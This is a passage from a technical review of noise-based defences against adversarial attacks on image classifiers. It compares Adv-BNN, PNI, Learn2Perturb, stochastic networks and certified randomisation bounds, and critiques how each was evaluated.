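This is the general objective with cross-entropy as the loss and $\lambda = \alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of training images. Bayes' rule gives $\alpha = 1$. The paper allows smaller values because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large model. Without the attacker, using an $\alpha$ below 1 is equivalent to counting every training image $1/\alpha$ times.

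In their published code, the gradient for $s_i = \ln\sigma_i$ includes a constant $-1/N$, the derivative of the entropy reward. This constant keeps the noise from shrinking to zero, because the part of the gradient that comes from the loss carries a factor of $\sigma_i$ and fades as $\sigma_i$ falls. The constant is small, though, so with $N = 50{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$, a weight with a curvature of 1 settles at $\sigma \approx 0.0045$. Such a small value makes sense if $\sigma$ is supposed to express uncertainty about a weight, which should shrink as the amount of data grows. It is less clearly a good noise scale for a defence, because the size of the attack affects it only indirectly, by changing the curvature of the loss.

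At prediction time Adv-BNN averages class probabilities over several draws, and 10 to 20 were enough. The authors compared it with standard adversarial training under PGD:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, Adv-BNN | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
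| STL-10 | 0.035 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 48.7% | 47.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |

A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended one. Liu and colleagues concluded that combining noise with adversarial training gives more robustness than either does alone.

The attack behind these numbers was weak. It drew one new set of weights at each PGD step, on the assumption that the noise would cancel over many steps. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and averaging those signs over many steps is not equivalent to taking the sign of the average gradient. If a coordinate's gradient is Gaussian across draws with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, against 76% for a mean over 50 draws. Running the attack for longer need not help much, because the perturbation keeps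 jittering within the allowed region. The paper reports little change with 1,000 steps and interprets this as a sign of robustness.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test with EOT. On STL-10, the robust accuracy of Adv-BNN fell from 37.6% to 30.3% at radius 0.035, and from 21.1% to 8.6% at radius 0.07. A better-tuned run of plain adversarial training reached 30.6% and 10.8%. Using EOT in training as well raised Adv-BNN to 31.2% and 13.4%, but Zimmermann thought its lead might be due to the choice of hyperparameters. Neither version of Adv-BNN showed the claimed ten-point gain in robustness over the better-tuned baseline. The original version may still have an advantage in clean accuracy, with 59.9% against the baseline's 53.9% at nearly equal robustness for the smaller radius. These results cover only one small dataset, because problems in the published code kept Zimmermann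 from testing the other two.

### The PAC-Bayes reading

Expected loss plus divergence from a prior also has a justification that does not require anyone to believe in the prior. PAC-Bayes theory bounds how much worse a randomised predictor does on new data than on its training data. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) states a standard form of the result. Fix a distribution $P$ over predictors before seeing the $n$ training examples, and let $Q$ be any distribution chosen afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\tau$ over the training set,

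$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L(h)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\tau)}{2n}},$$

where $L$ is the true risk and $\hat L$ the training risk. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the classical theory concerns a predictor drawn afresh for each input, which is the single-draw prediction of a randomised classifier. Both terms on the right then have counterparts in the training objective. The expected loss measures how well the draws fit the data, and the divergence is the price of having moved away from $P$.

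With 50,000 examples and $\tau = 0.05$, a divergence of 5,000 adds 0.22 to the bound on the error rate. If each of a network's million weights contributes 0.1, the divergence is 100,000 and the added term reaches 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Noise helps here because of the logarithm in the divergence, which makes the divergence from a Gaussian prior infinite in the limit $\sigma \to 0$, where the network is deterministic.

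To get an adversarial guarantee, one can replace the loss of each draw with its worst loss over $\delta$. The theorem needs a loss defined for each predictor separately, so the maximum goes inside the expectation and the bound applies to $R_{\mathrm{seen}}$. The bound also holds for $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, but it does not reflect any reduction in risk from keeping the draw secret.

Sabanayagam and colleagues carry this out for linear regression, where the worst perturbation has a closed form. An attacker who can move $x$ by a distance $\epsilon$ pushes it along $\theta$ and turns the error $|y - \theta^\top x|$ into $|y - \theta^\top x| + \epsilon\|\theta\|$. If $\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta)$ is the resulting loss summed over the data and $\pi$ the prior, the distribution that minimises expected loss plus divergence is

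$$q(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with an adversarial loss in place of the usual one. In experiments, this "robust posterior" withstood attacks better than the ordinary posterior, and the PAC-Bayes certificates gave non-trivial guarantees. Deep networks lack this closed form, and their bounds are usually looser.

Much recent work uses the noise to prove results about deterministic networks. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a bound by Neyshabur and colleagues for a network with fixed weights. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, adding the noise to the weights changes no score by as much as $\gamma/4$ on any input. Then the error rate without noise is at most the share of training examples on which the right class leads by $\gamma$ or less, plus a term that grows with the divergence. A network that tolerates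 more noise has a smaller divergence and so a better bound. Earlier versions assumed that the noise on different weights was independent. *S2O* drops this assumption, derives a bound for robust error that depends on the correlations between weights, and adds a penalty on those correlations to adversarial training. It reports gains in robustness and generalisation across several datasets and architectures.

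All these bounds limit the gap between training and test performance. They do not show whether a randomised classifier has a lower adversarial risk on the training data than a deterministic one. The divergence term would keep the noise from shrinking to zero even if the noise gave no protection against an attacker.

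## The view that learned noise improves accuracy and robustness together

A defender can also leave out the regularisation term and let adversarial training determine how much noise to keep. Proponents see noise as a regulariser, like dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network generalises better to new images. They expect noise to help with attacked images for much the same reason. Learning the noise this way should make the network more robust without reducing its clean accuracy.

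The claimed improvement is relative to adversarial training, which already lowers clean accuracy a lot. In experiments by Rakin and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of ResNet-20, a small residual network, from 92.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10. The claim is that learned noise can raise clean accuracy above 83.8% and also improve robustness, not that it restores accuracy to 92.1%.

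### Random Self-Ensemble: noise set by hand

The approach grew out of a simpler defence, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), in which the designer chooses the noise. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* put a noise layer before every convolution. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the input image, whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 deeper in the network. The paper trained the network on the expected loss over this noise, without adversarial examples. At prediction time it averaged the class probabilities over several draws of the noise, and about ten were enough.

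The network has to be trained with the noise. Adding noise to a network trained without it reduced clean accuracy to about 20%. The main test used the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. At $c = 0.03$, the RSE network correctly classified 86% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9% for an undefended network. More noise improved accuracy under strong attacks but lowered it under weak ones. Averaging over 50 draws of the noise gave accuracy about eight points higher than a single draw until the attack became very strong, when the single draw did better. The single draw also did better for the linear classifier beyond the margin.

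To explain these results, the paper derives the curvature penalty described in the previous section and treats it as a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. That step is loose, because a steep straight line has no curvature. Bishop's analysis supports the conclusion better, because the penalty it derives includes squared slopes.

Rakin and colleagues thought that RSE worked mainly by giving the attacker noisy gradients. RSE reached only 40% accuracy against PGD, on a larger network than theirs. They proposed a simple test to distinguish this mechanism from real regularisation, which should raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. However, a defence can pass this test and still mask gradients, because noise too small to change many predictions on clean images may be large enough to flip the signs of small gradients.

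### Parametric Noise Injection: noise learned under attack

Their own method, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), replaces each weight $w_i$ in a layer with

$$\hat w_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer and $\alpha$ is a learned coefficient. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is a tenth as spread out as the weights. Each layer has a single $\alpha$, so ResNet-20 needs only 20 extra parameters on top of its 270,000. Because $s$ grows with the weights, the network can't drown out the noise by making all its weights larger. It has to lower $\alpha$.

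Training treats $\alpha$ like any other parameter. Every $\alpha$ starts at 0.25, and the authors exempt it from weight decay, which would pull it towards zero. The loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

$$L = 0.5\,\ell(x, y; \hat w) + 0.5\,\ell(x + \delta, y; \hat w).$$

In terms of the general objective, $\lambda$ is zero for the noise. The authors still expect $\alpha$ to settle at an equilibrium, because too much noise lowers accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and too little fails to regularise. The first version of their paper described this as a game in which more noise strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy on clean images.

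The table shows results for ResNet-20 trained with parametric noise injection (PNI) in three ways and tested on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step PGD attack at radius 8/255. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Training | Noise at test | Learned $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI, ordinary training | on | 0.009 or less | 92.11% | 0.00% |
| PNI, adversarial training, attack omits the noise | on | 5.856 in one layer, 0.006 or less elsewhere | 71.00% | 18.11% |
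| PNI, adversarial training, attack includes the noise | on | 0.049 to 0.771 in the first five layers, 0.033 or less elsewhere | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| The same network | off | not used | 85.48% | 31.45% |
| Adversarial training without noise | none | none | 83.84% | 39.14% |

Under ordinary training the noise nearly vanished, as the theory predicts, and so did the robustness. Adversarial training also failed when the attack left out the noise. The authors attribute the value of 5.856 to a probable explosion of the gradients. A mismatch may have contributed, since perturbations made for the noise-free network are not necessarily hard for the noisy one, and training can then lower the loss by making the two networks differ more.

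With noise in the attack as well, PNI beat plain adversarial training by 1.1 points on clean images and 6.8 points under PGD. Most of the noise that survived was in the first five layers. In the final layer $\alpha$ fell to 0.001, which fits the argument that zero-mean noise there can't lower the expected cross-entropy. (Many of the later convolutional layers ended up just as low, so this is weak support.)

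### Switching the noise off

The fourth row is the hardest result to reconcile with the regularisation view. A regulariser such as dropout adds noise during training, and the network keeps the benefit after the noise is removed. Here, removing the noise raised clean accuracy slightly but cut robust accuracy from 45.94% to 31.45%, almost eight points below plain adversarial training. The weights learned with PNI were therefore less robust on their own than weights learned without noise.

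Rakin and colleagues found the same pattern wherever they added the noise. They tried six versions, with noise on the weights, the input, the signals entering or leaving each layer, and two combinations of these. Under PGD, all six beat plain adversarial training by four to seven points with the noise on, but did worse than it with the noise off, at 31% to 35%. They also tried seven network sizes with noise on the weights. With the noise off, only the deepest network, ResNet-56, was still more robust than its baseline, at 41.6% against 40.1%.

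So the gain comes from noise at prediction time. Either the noise makes the network harder to attack, because the attacker can't know which noise will be drawn, or it only makes PGD worse at finding adversarial perturbations that still exist.

### Why the authors rule out gradient masking

Rakin and colleagues raise the second possibility and reject it. They check for the five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed, and find none. For example, PGD does more damage than a single gradient step, and accuracy falls to zero when the attack has no size limit.

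They also attacked a PNI network with perturbations made on a plain adversarially trained network, and the other way round. Both networks kept about 75% accuracy. They conclude that noise barely weakens PGD, since perturbations made on the noisy network should otherwise have transferred less well. That test used ResNet-18. In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) repeated it on ResNet-18 and the smaller ResNet-20. On ResNet-18 the two directions again gave similar accuracy, 68% and 67%. On ResNet-20, PNI kept 58% against perturbations made on the plain network, while the plain network kept 63% against those made on PNI. This difference would be expected if the noise weakened the attack, but also if PNI were simply the less robust of the two.

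The PNI paper's last argument is that if misleading gradients were protecting PNI, an attack with enough steps would eventually break it. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD levelled off at about 40 steps, and PNI was still more accurate than plain adversarial training at 100 steps. But each of the 100 steps still takes the sign of a gradient from a single noise draw, as in the original test of Adv-BNN, so the longer attack does not use more draws per step.

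Jeddi and colleagues averaged the gradient over 80 draws of the noise at every step. PNI's accuracy was 48.65%, less than a point below the 49.42% they measured for ResNet-18 under their ordinary seven-step attack. This is better evidence for PNI than anything in the original paper. But the test varied only the number of draws, and an attack with many draws and more steps could still lower accuracy further.

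Results on other attacks were mixed. C&W needed a 10% larger perturbation to fool PNI on ResNet-18 than to fool plain adversarial training, but about the same size on a widened ResNet-20. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores, succeeded on 58% of 200 images with PNI and on nearly 80% without it. PNI's noise makes the scores random and the gradients harder to estimate, so the lower success rate could reflect poorer estimates rather than greater robustness.

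### Whether clean accuracy really improves

PNI's gain in clean accuracy was small from the start. Across the seven network sizes, it beat plain adversarial training in five cases, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and did worse in two. Other groups then trained networks with PNI. *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) did so on ResNet-20 and a wider network, WideResNet-28-4. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack of seven to ten steps.

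| Who trained PNI | Network and dataset | Plain adversarial training | PNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.8% / 39.1% | 84.9% / 45.9% |
| Zheltonozhskii and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.8% / 39.1% | 82.8% / 46.1% |
| Jeddi and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.5% / 43.9% | 87.2% / 49.4% |
| Zheltonozhskii and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 38.6% | 84.6% / 53.3% |
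| Zheltonozhskii and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% / 16.7% | 54.0% / 23.7% |

PNI improves accuracy under PGD in all five rows, but it improves clean accuracy in only two. In the other three, clean accuracy falls by 1.0 to 2.6 points. PNI therefore meets the paper's own criterion, that a regulariser should not reduce clean accuracy, on only some of the networks.

It is also unclear how much a network gains from learning the noise scale. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compared PNI with a network that had hand-tuned noise on its input and on the signals between layers. Both used adversarial training, and the hand-tuned network was more robust in most cases. Letting training adjust the noise in that network, as PNI does, usually lowered the noise too far and made the network much less robust.

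### Learn2Perturb: a separate noise scale for every feature

Jeddi and colleagues saw the same drift in PNI itself. The average noise coefficient moved towards zero over training, even under adversarial training, so a PNI network's robustness depends partly on when training stops. Their method, Learn2Perturb, brings back a regularisation term.

It adds Gaussian noise to the output of each residual block and learns a separate standard deviation $\theta_j$ for every element of that output, where PNI has one coefficient per layer. The objective is

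$$\min_{W,\theta}\; L(W, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sum_j \sqrt{\theta_j},$$

where $L$ again weights clean and attacked images equally and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. Like the entropy reward, the square root has a slope that grows without limit near zero, so the noise can't settle there. (A hard lower bound guards against it as well.) The divisor $\tau$ increases from epoch to epoch, which weakens the reward and lets the noise level off.

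Training starts with 20 epochs without noise, then alternates between two steps. The first updates the weights with the noise scales fixed, so the network learns to classify despite the noise. The second updates the noise scales with the weights fixed, which usually makes classification harder again.

On ResNet-18, Learn2Perturb reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 56.1% accuracy under PGD, against 85.5% and 43.9% for plain adversarial training. On ResNet-56, the gain under PGD was larger, at almost 15 points, but clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. When the attack averaged gradients over 80 draws of the noise, Learn2Perturb's accuracy was 53.3%, which was a larger drop than PNI's but still a higher accuracy.

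When only the reward updates the noise scales, and the classification loss does not, ResNet-18's accuracy drops to 82.5% on clean inputs and 53.3% under PGD. Both figures are higher when the loss also updates the scales, because it can then limit noise that would cause too many errors. The two variants differ in nothing else, so this comparison is some of the best support for the view that the noise should be learned.

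The paper's C&W results warrant more caution. This version of the attack does not limit the perturbation's size, so it fools a deterministic network every time. It stops as soon as a wrong class is ahead, unless the attacker requires a lead of $\kappa$ for that class. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 5 cut accuracy from 83.6% to 34.8% for Learn2Perturb and from 66.9% to 0.8% for PNI. The high figures at $\kappa = 0$ mostly measure how easily noise undoes a perturbation that only just works, and RSE's good results against C&W may partly have the same cause.

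### Rewarding noise without adversarial training

Other researchers dropped the attack from training altogether, which makes training much cheaper and avoids its cost in clean accuracy. Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, built SE-SNN, in which a layer computes both a mean and a standard deviation for each of its outputs and then samples from that Gaussian. The amount of noise therefore varies from image to image. The regularisation term is

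$$\max(0,\; b - \ln\sigma),$$

averaged over units and images. It rewards entropy until $\ln\sigma$ reaches the margin $b$. The authors derive it from the KL divergence by letting the variance of the prior go to infinity, which removes the penalties on large means and large noise and leaves only the reward. In their adversarial experiments $b$ is 16, so the reward would stop only at a $\sigma$ of about nine million. In practice that is no cap at all, and the network can collect the reward by scaling up its signals along with the noise.

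SE-SNN outperformed RSE and Adv-BNN on attacked images, even when trained only on clean ones. Yu and colleagues correctly averaged gradients over noise draws, but they ran the adversarial tests only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is far easier to classify than CIFAR-10. They also found that RSE did well against C&W but very badly against a one-step gradient attack, and that retuning its noise by hand didn't help. SE-SNN resisted both attacks at the same settings, which they count in favour of learned noise.

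Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, went further and deliberately removed the cap. Their network, MFDV-SNN, adds zero-mean noise to the features just before the final linear layer. The training objective rewards the logarithm of the noise scale in every dimension, and weight decay keeps the weights from growing. They argue that more uncertainty brings more robustness, and their results look like the strongest success for the view. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 92.9% for an undefended network, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 79.6%, compared with 2.3%. Averaging over 80 noise draws at each attack step lowered the PGD figure only to 79.2%. The next best stochastic network in their comparison, by Eustratiadis and colleagues, reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4%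 under PGD. Neither network used adversarial training, and the adversarially trained networks in the comparison reached at most 59% under PGD.

The placement of the noise raises a problem for this result. Zero-mean noise added just before a linear layer only adds zero-mean noise to the scores, so averaging the scores over enough draws gives the same prediction as the network without noise. Either that deterministic network is about 80% robust despite being trained without adversarial examples, or the attack fails to find adversarial perturbations that exist, or the protection depends on using only a few draws (15 in the paper). A PGD attack on the network with its noise switched off would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for PNI.

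### The shape of the noise

PNI treats all the weights in a layer alike and gives each one independent noise. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues kept the adversarial training but let the noise on different weights be correlated, with covariance

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is diagonal and $V$ has five columns, so the noise alone has six parameters for every weight. On ResNet-20, this "colored noise" raised accuracy under PGD from PNI's 46.1% to 48.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 78.5%. The trade-off was much better on WideResNet-28-4, where accuracy under PGD rose by 2.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.2. The paper presents these results as evidence of true robustness. But accuracy on ResNet-20 fell from 48.8% to about 33% as the number of attack steps increased, without the early levelling-off that Rakin and colleagues saw on a larger network.

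*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, from June 2026, takes its idea of correlated noise from the brain. Neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same stimulus, and the variation is correlated across neurons. The authors suspected that such variation might be useful if it lay mostly in directions that don't matter for telling things apart.

They tested this on a small convolutional network that classifies greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained it normally, attacked the training images, and recorded how much each attack changed the signals at the second convolutional layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest on clean images. This taught the later layers to ignore movement in the directions that attacks use. For comparison, they tried noise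 that kept each unit's variance but dropped the correlations between units, and noise with the same variance for every unit. They scaled all three kinds of noise to the same average variance.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.16, mean accuracy over ten runs was as follows.

| Attack | Correlated noise | Separate variance per unit | Same variance for all units | No noise |
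|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD (sets its own step size) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square (uses only scores) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The first three columns use the same total amount of noise, so the differences between them come from its shape. The advantage of correlated noise was smaller against weaker attacks and could disappear in the first layer, where separate variances gave 56% and correlated noise 49% at radius 0.1 under AutoPGD. Noise worked best in the early convolutional layers, which is also where most of PNI's noise remained.

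The covariance did not have to come from the attack used in the test. Covariances from three different gradient attacks worked about equally well, and one measured on images with random Gaussian noise gave similar results. At radius 0.04, the Gaussian covariance gave 69% accuracy under AutoPGD, against 72% for a covariance from AutoPGD itself. At 0.18, the figures were 33% and 25%. Correlated noise may therefore not need adversarial examples, which would mean it takes less compute than PNI or Learn2Perturb.

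But these experiments do not show accuracy and robustness rising together. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, both in the small network and in a vision transformer tested on CIFAR-10, and high noise levels worked best against gradient attacks. Ordinary adversarial training was also more robust, with 74% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.1 compared with 57% for correlated noise. The authors take the drop in clean accuracy as a sign that they have not yet found the best shape for the noise.

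## The view that noise provably limits what an attacker gains

Most doubts about learned noise are about whether a better attack than PGD or C&W would have succeeded. Other researchers avoid this problem by proving a bound on how much any perturbation of a given size can raise the error rate, however the attacker finds it.

### Bounding the gap between clean and adversarial risk

Pinot and colleagues call a randomised classifier robust if a small change to the input changes its label distribution only a little. They measure the change in the distribution by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of labels. If "cat", "dog" and "fox" have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for one image and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for another, the distance is 0.2.

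Write $\alpha$ for the radius of the attack, which leaves $\epsilon$ free for the bound. The classifier is robust at level $\epsilon$ if, for every input $x$,

$$\|\delta\| \le \alpha \;\Longrightarrow\; D_{TV}\left(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\right) \le \epsilon.$$

The main theorem is then

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} \le R + \epsilon.$$

Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ can raise the total probability of any set of labels by at most $\epsilon$, and this includes the set of wrong labels for an image. The bound holds for every allowed $\delta$, including the worst one, and averaging over the data gives the theorem. The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds $\delta$, so the same limit applies to EOT with a million draws per step as to a single gradient step.

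The theorem is about $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, though, so it no longer applies if the attacker sees the draw.

Pinot and colleagues also bound how much worse such a classifier does on new data than on its $n$ training images. The main term grows with $\sqrt{NK/n}$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $N$ is the number of balls of radius $\alpha$ needed to cover the training images. If no two images are close enough to share a ball, $N = n$ and the bound exceeds 1. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too large to be informative in high dimensions.

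### Gaussian noise on the input

The theorem is only useful if someone can build a classifier with a known $\epsilon$. Adding Gaussian noise to the image does this for any network. The noisy versions of $x$ and $x+\delta$ follow two Gaussians with the same spread, whose centres are at most $\alpha$ apart. The best way to tell them apart is to cut the space halfway between the centres. When the centres are exactly $\alpha$ apart, one Gaussian has probability $\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma)$ on its own side of the cut and the other has $1-\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma)$ there. The distance is the difference,

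$$\epsilon = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

This is a distance between distributions of images, but the theorem concerns the distance between distributions of labels. By the data-processing inequality, the second distance is no larger than the first, because applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the distance between their distributions. Here, the probability of any set of labels is the probability of the set of noisy images that the network maps to those labels, and that probability differs by at most $\epsilon$ between the two image distributions.

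For an $\ell_2$ radius of $\alpha = 0.5$, a noise scale of $\sigma = 0.5$ gives $\epsilon = 2\Phi(0.5) - 1 = 0.383$. Halving the noise to $\sigma = 0.25$ gives $\epsilon = 2\Phi(1) - 1 = 0.683$, so even a network with perfect clean accuracy is guaranteed only 32% accuracy under attack.

More noise makes $\epsilon$ smaller but also lowers clean accuracy. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues measured this drop on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019). The last column of the table is their clean accuracy minus $\epsilon$.

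| Noise scale $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | $\epsilon$ at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 1.000 | none |
| 0.32 | 87.6% | 0.565 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 0.383 | 44% |

The later paper by Pinot and colleagues reports a clean accuracy of over 82% and a guarantee of 45% at the same radius. The guarantee is the better of the total-variation bound and a second bound, which uses the Rényi divergence and the entropy of the labels. The printed formula for the second bound has $\sigma$ where the proof has $\sigma^2$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, this makes the bound look tighter than it is, which may account for the extra point.

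The radius of 0.5 is small. These images have colour values from −1 to 1, so it corresponds to 0.25 on the more common scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by little more than 1 out of 255. Pinot and colleagues call the guarantees insufficient beyond this radius.

The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10 is far outside the range the theorem covers. In the 2019 experiments, a network with $\sigma = 0.5$ kept 58.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 80 noise draws per step, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. The attack could change each colour value by 0.06, so its $\ell_2$ length could reach $0.06\sqrt{3072} = 3.3$. At that length $\epsilon$ is 0.999, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The 58.7% is therefore a test result without a guarantee, and it is probably too high.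 A network with no defence kept 38.4% in what appears to be the same test, whereas PGD usually reduces the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero. Pinot and colleagues also expected their results to weaken if the attack used many more draws.

### Why the argument does not carry over to noise on the weights

Adding noise to the input is equivalent to adding correlated noise to the first layer's biases, so input noise is a kind of parameter noise. The guarantee covers this case, but it becomes weaker when the noise enters deeper in the network and changes form when the noise is on the weights.

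For noise at a hidden layer, the bound of Pinot and colleagues depends on the sensitivity of the layers before it, meaning the furthest that an allowed perturbation can move the signal where the noise enters. If those layers can stretch a perturbation to ten times its length, a perturbation of 0.5 can become a shift of 5. It then takes $\sigma = 5$ to get the $\epsilon$ of 0.383 that $\sigma = 0.5$ gave at the input. If the noise is correlated, its smallest variance in any direction sets the bound, because the attacker may be able to push the signal in that direction. Layers after the noise don't affect the bound. The sensitivity of several layers is hard to compute, and training can change it.

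A further problem with noise on the weights is that the proof for Gaussian noise compares two distributions with different centres but the same spread. With weight noise, the spread grows with the length of the incoming signal, so an attacker who changes that length also changes the spread. In a wide layer, a small change is enough to spoil the bound. If a layer has 1,000 outputs with independent noise, and the attacker lengthens the signal by 5% without changing the mean of any output, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is already about 0.72. The distribution of each output changes only slightly, but these changes add up across the layer.

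Weight noise can still give some protection, as the lower bound on the linear classifier's accuracy showed. But that bound came from the geometry of the linear model, and there is no equally simple formula for a deep network.

### Weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis and colleagues avoid both difficulties by adding the noise just before the last linear layer, where its effect on the scores is easy to calculate. For two classes, with labels −1 and +1, their classifier goes by the sign of

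$$h(x) = w^\top(f(x) + z) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $f(x)$ is the signal from the earlier layers. Let $\tilde h(x) = w^\top f(x) + b$ be the score without noise. The noisy score is Gaussian with mean $\tilde h(x)$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the probability of an error is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-y\,\tilde h(x)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Now suppose that no allowed perturbation can change the noise-free score by more than $\Delta$. Under attack, the probability of an error is at most

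$$\Phi\left(\frac{-y\,\tilde h(x) + \Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

The two arguments differ by $\Delta/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, and the slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The attacker can therefore raise the probability of an error by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $w^\top\Sigma w = 4$, this bound is $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}) = 0.20$. The total-variation formula gives almost the same value, $2\Phi(0.25) - 1 = 0.197$. Both bounds compare two Gaussians a known distance apart, but the first replaces the curve $\Phi$ with a straight line.

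The bound shrinks as $w^\top\Sigma w$ grows, so Eustratiadis and colleagues reward that quantity during training. With $C$ classes and a weight vector $w_i$ for each, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln\left(w_i^\top\Sigma w_i\right) + \lambda\, w^\top w,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification loss. They found that the logarithm made training more reliable, because it keeps the reward from growing much faster than the classification loss. It also favours the classes with the least noise: raising a variance from 1 to 2 earns 0.69, but raising it from 4 to 5 earns only 0.22. The last term is the weight decay that any such reward needs, applied here to the last layer and the covariance.

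Correlated noise does better under this objective because it can align with the weight vector $w$. With two features, a $w$ of length 1 halfway between the axes, and a total noise variance of 2, independent noise gives the score a variance of 1, however the total is split between the features. Noise that lies entirely along $w$ gives the score a variance of 2, which lowers the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Independent noise could only match this if $w$ lay along an axis, which would restrict the classifier's decision boundaries. In an experiment with two features and independent noise, the network's weight vectors drifted towards the axes during training. The method learns correlated noise by multiplying a standard Gaussian sample by a lower triangular matrix $L$, so that $\Sigma = LL^\top$ is always a valid covariance.

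The objective doesn't strictly follow from the theorem, for two reasons. First, $\Delta$ doesn't appear in the objective. The weight decay doesn't stop the earlier layers from producing larger signals, so $\Delta$ can grow and make the noise matter less. Second, with more than two classes, a label changes only when the noise changes the difference between two scores. Noise along a direction that all the weight vectors share moves every score by the same amount, so the objective rewards it even though it doesn't affect any prediction.

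### The experiments with aligned noise

Eustratiadis and colleagues trained on clean images only and attacked with ten-step PGD, averaging the gradient over 50 noise draws at each step. On Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), they used a small network and a radius of 0.3. On the other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they used ResNet-18, which is larger, and a radius of 8/255.

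| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, correlated noise | PGD, no defence | PGD, independent noise | PGD, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 3.9% | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.7% |
| SVHN | 93.4% | 93.4% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.8% | 90.1% | 12.0% | 37.2% | 48.5% |

Correlated noise performed best on all four datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most about two points. Training the noise and the weights together also mattered. Training the network first and then fitting the noise with the weights frozen gave only 41.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 88–90% and did not improve accuracy under PGD.

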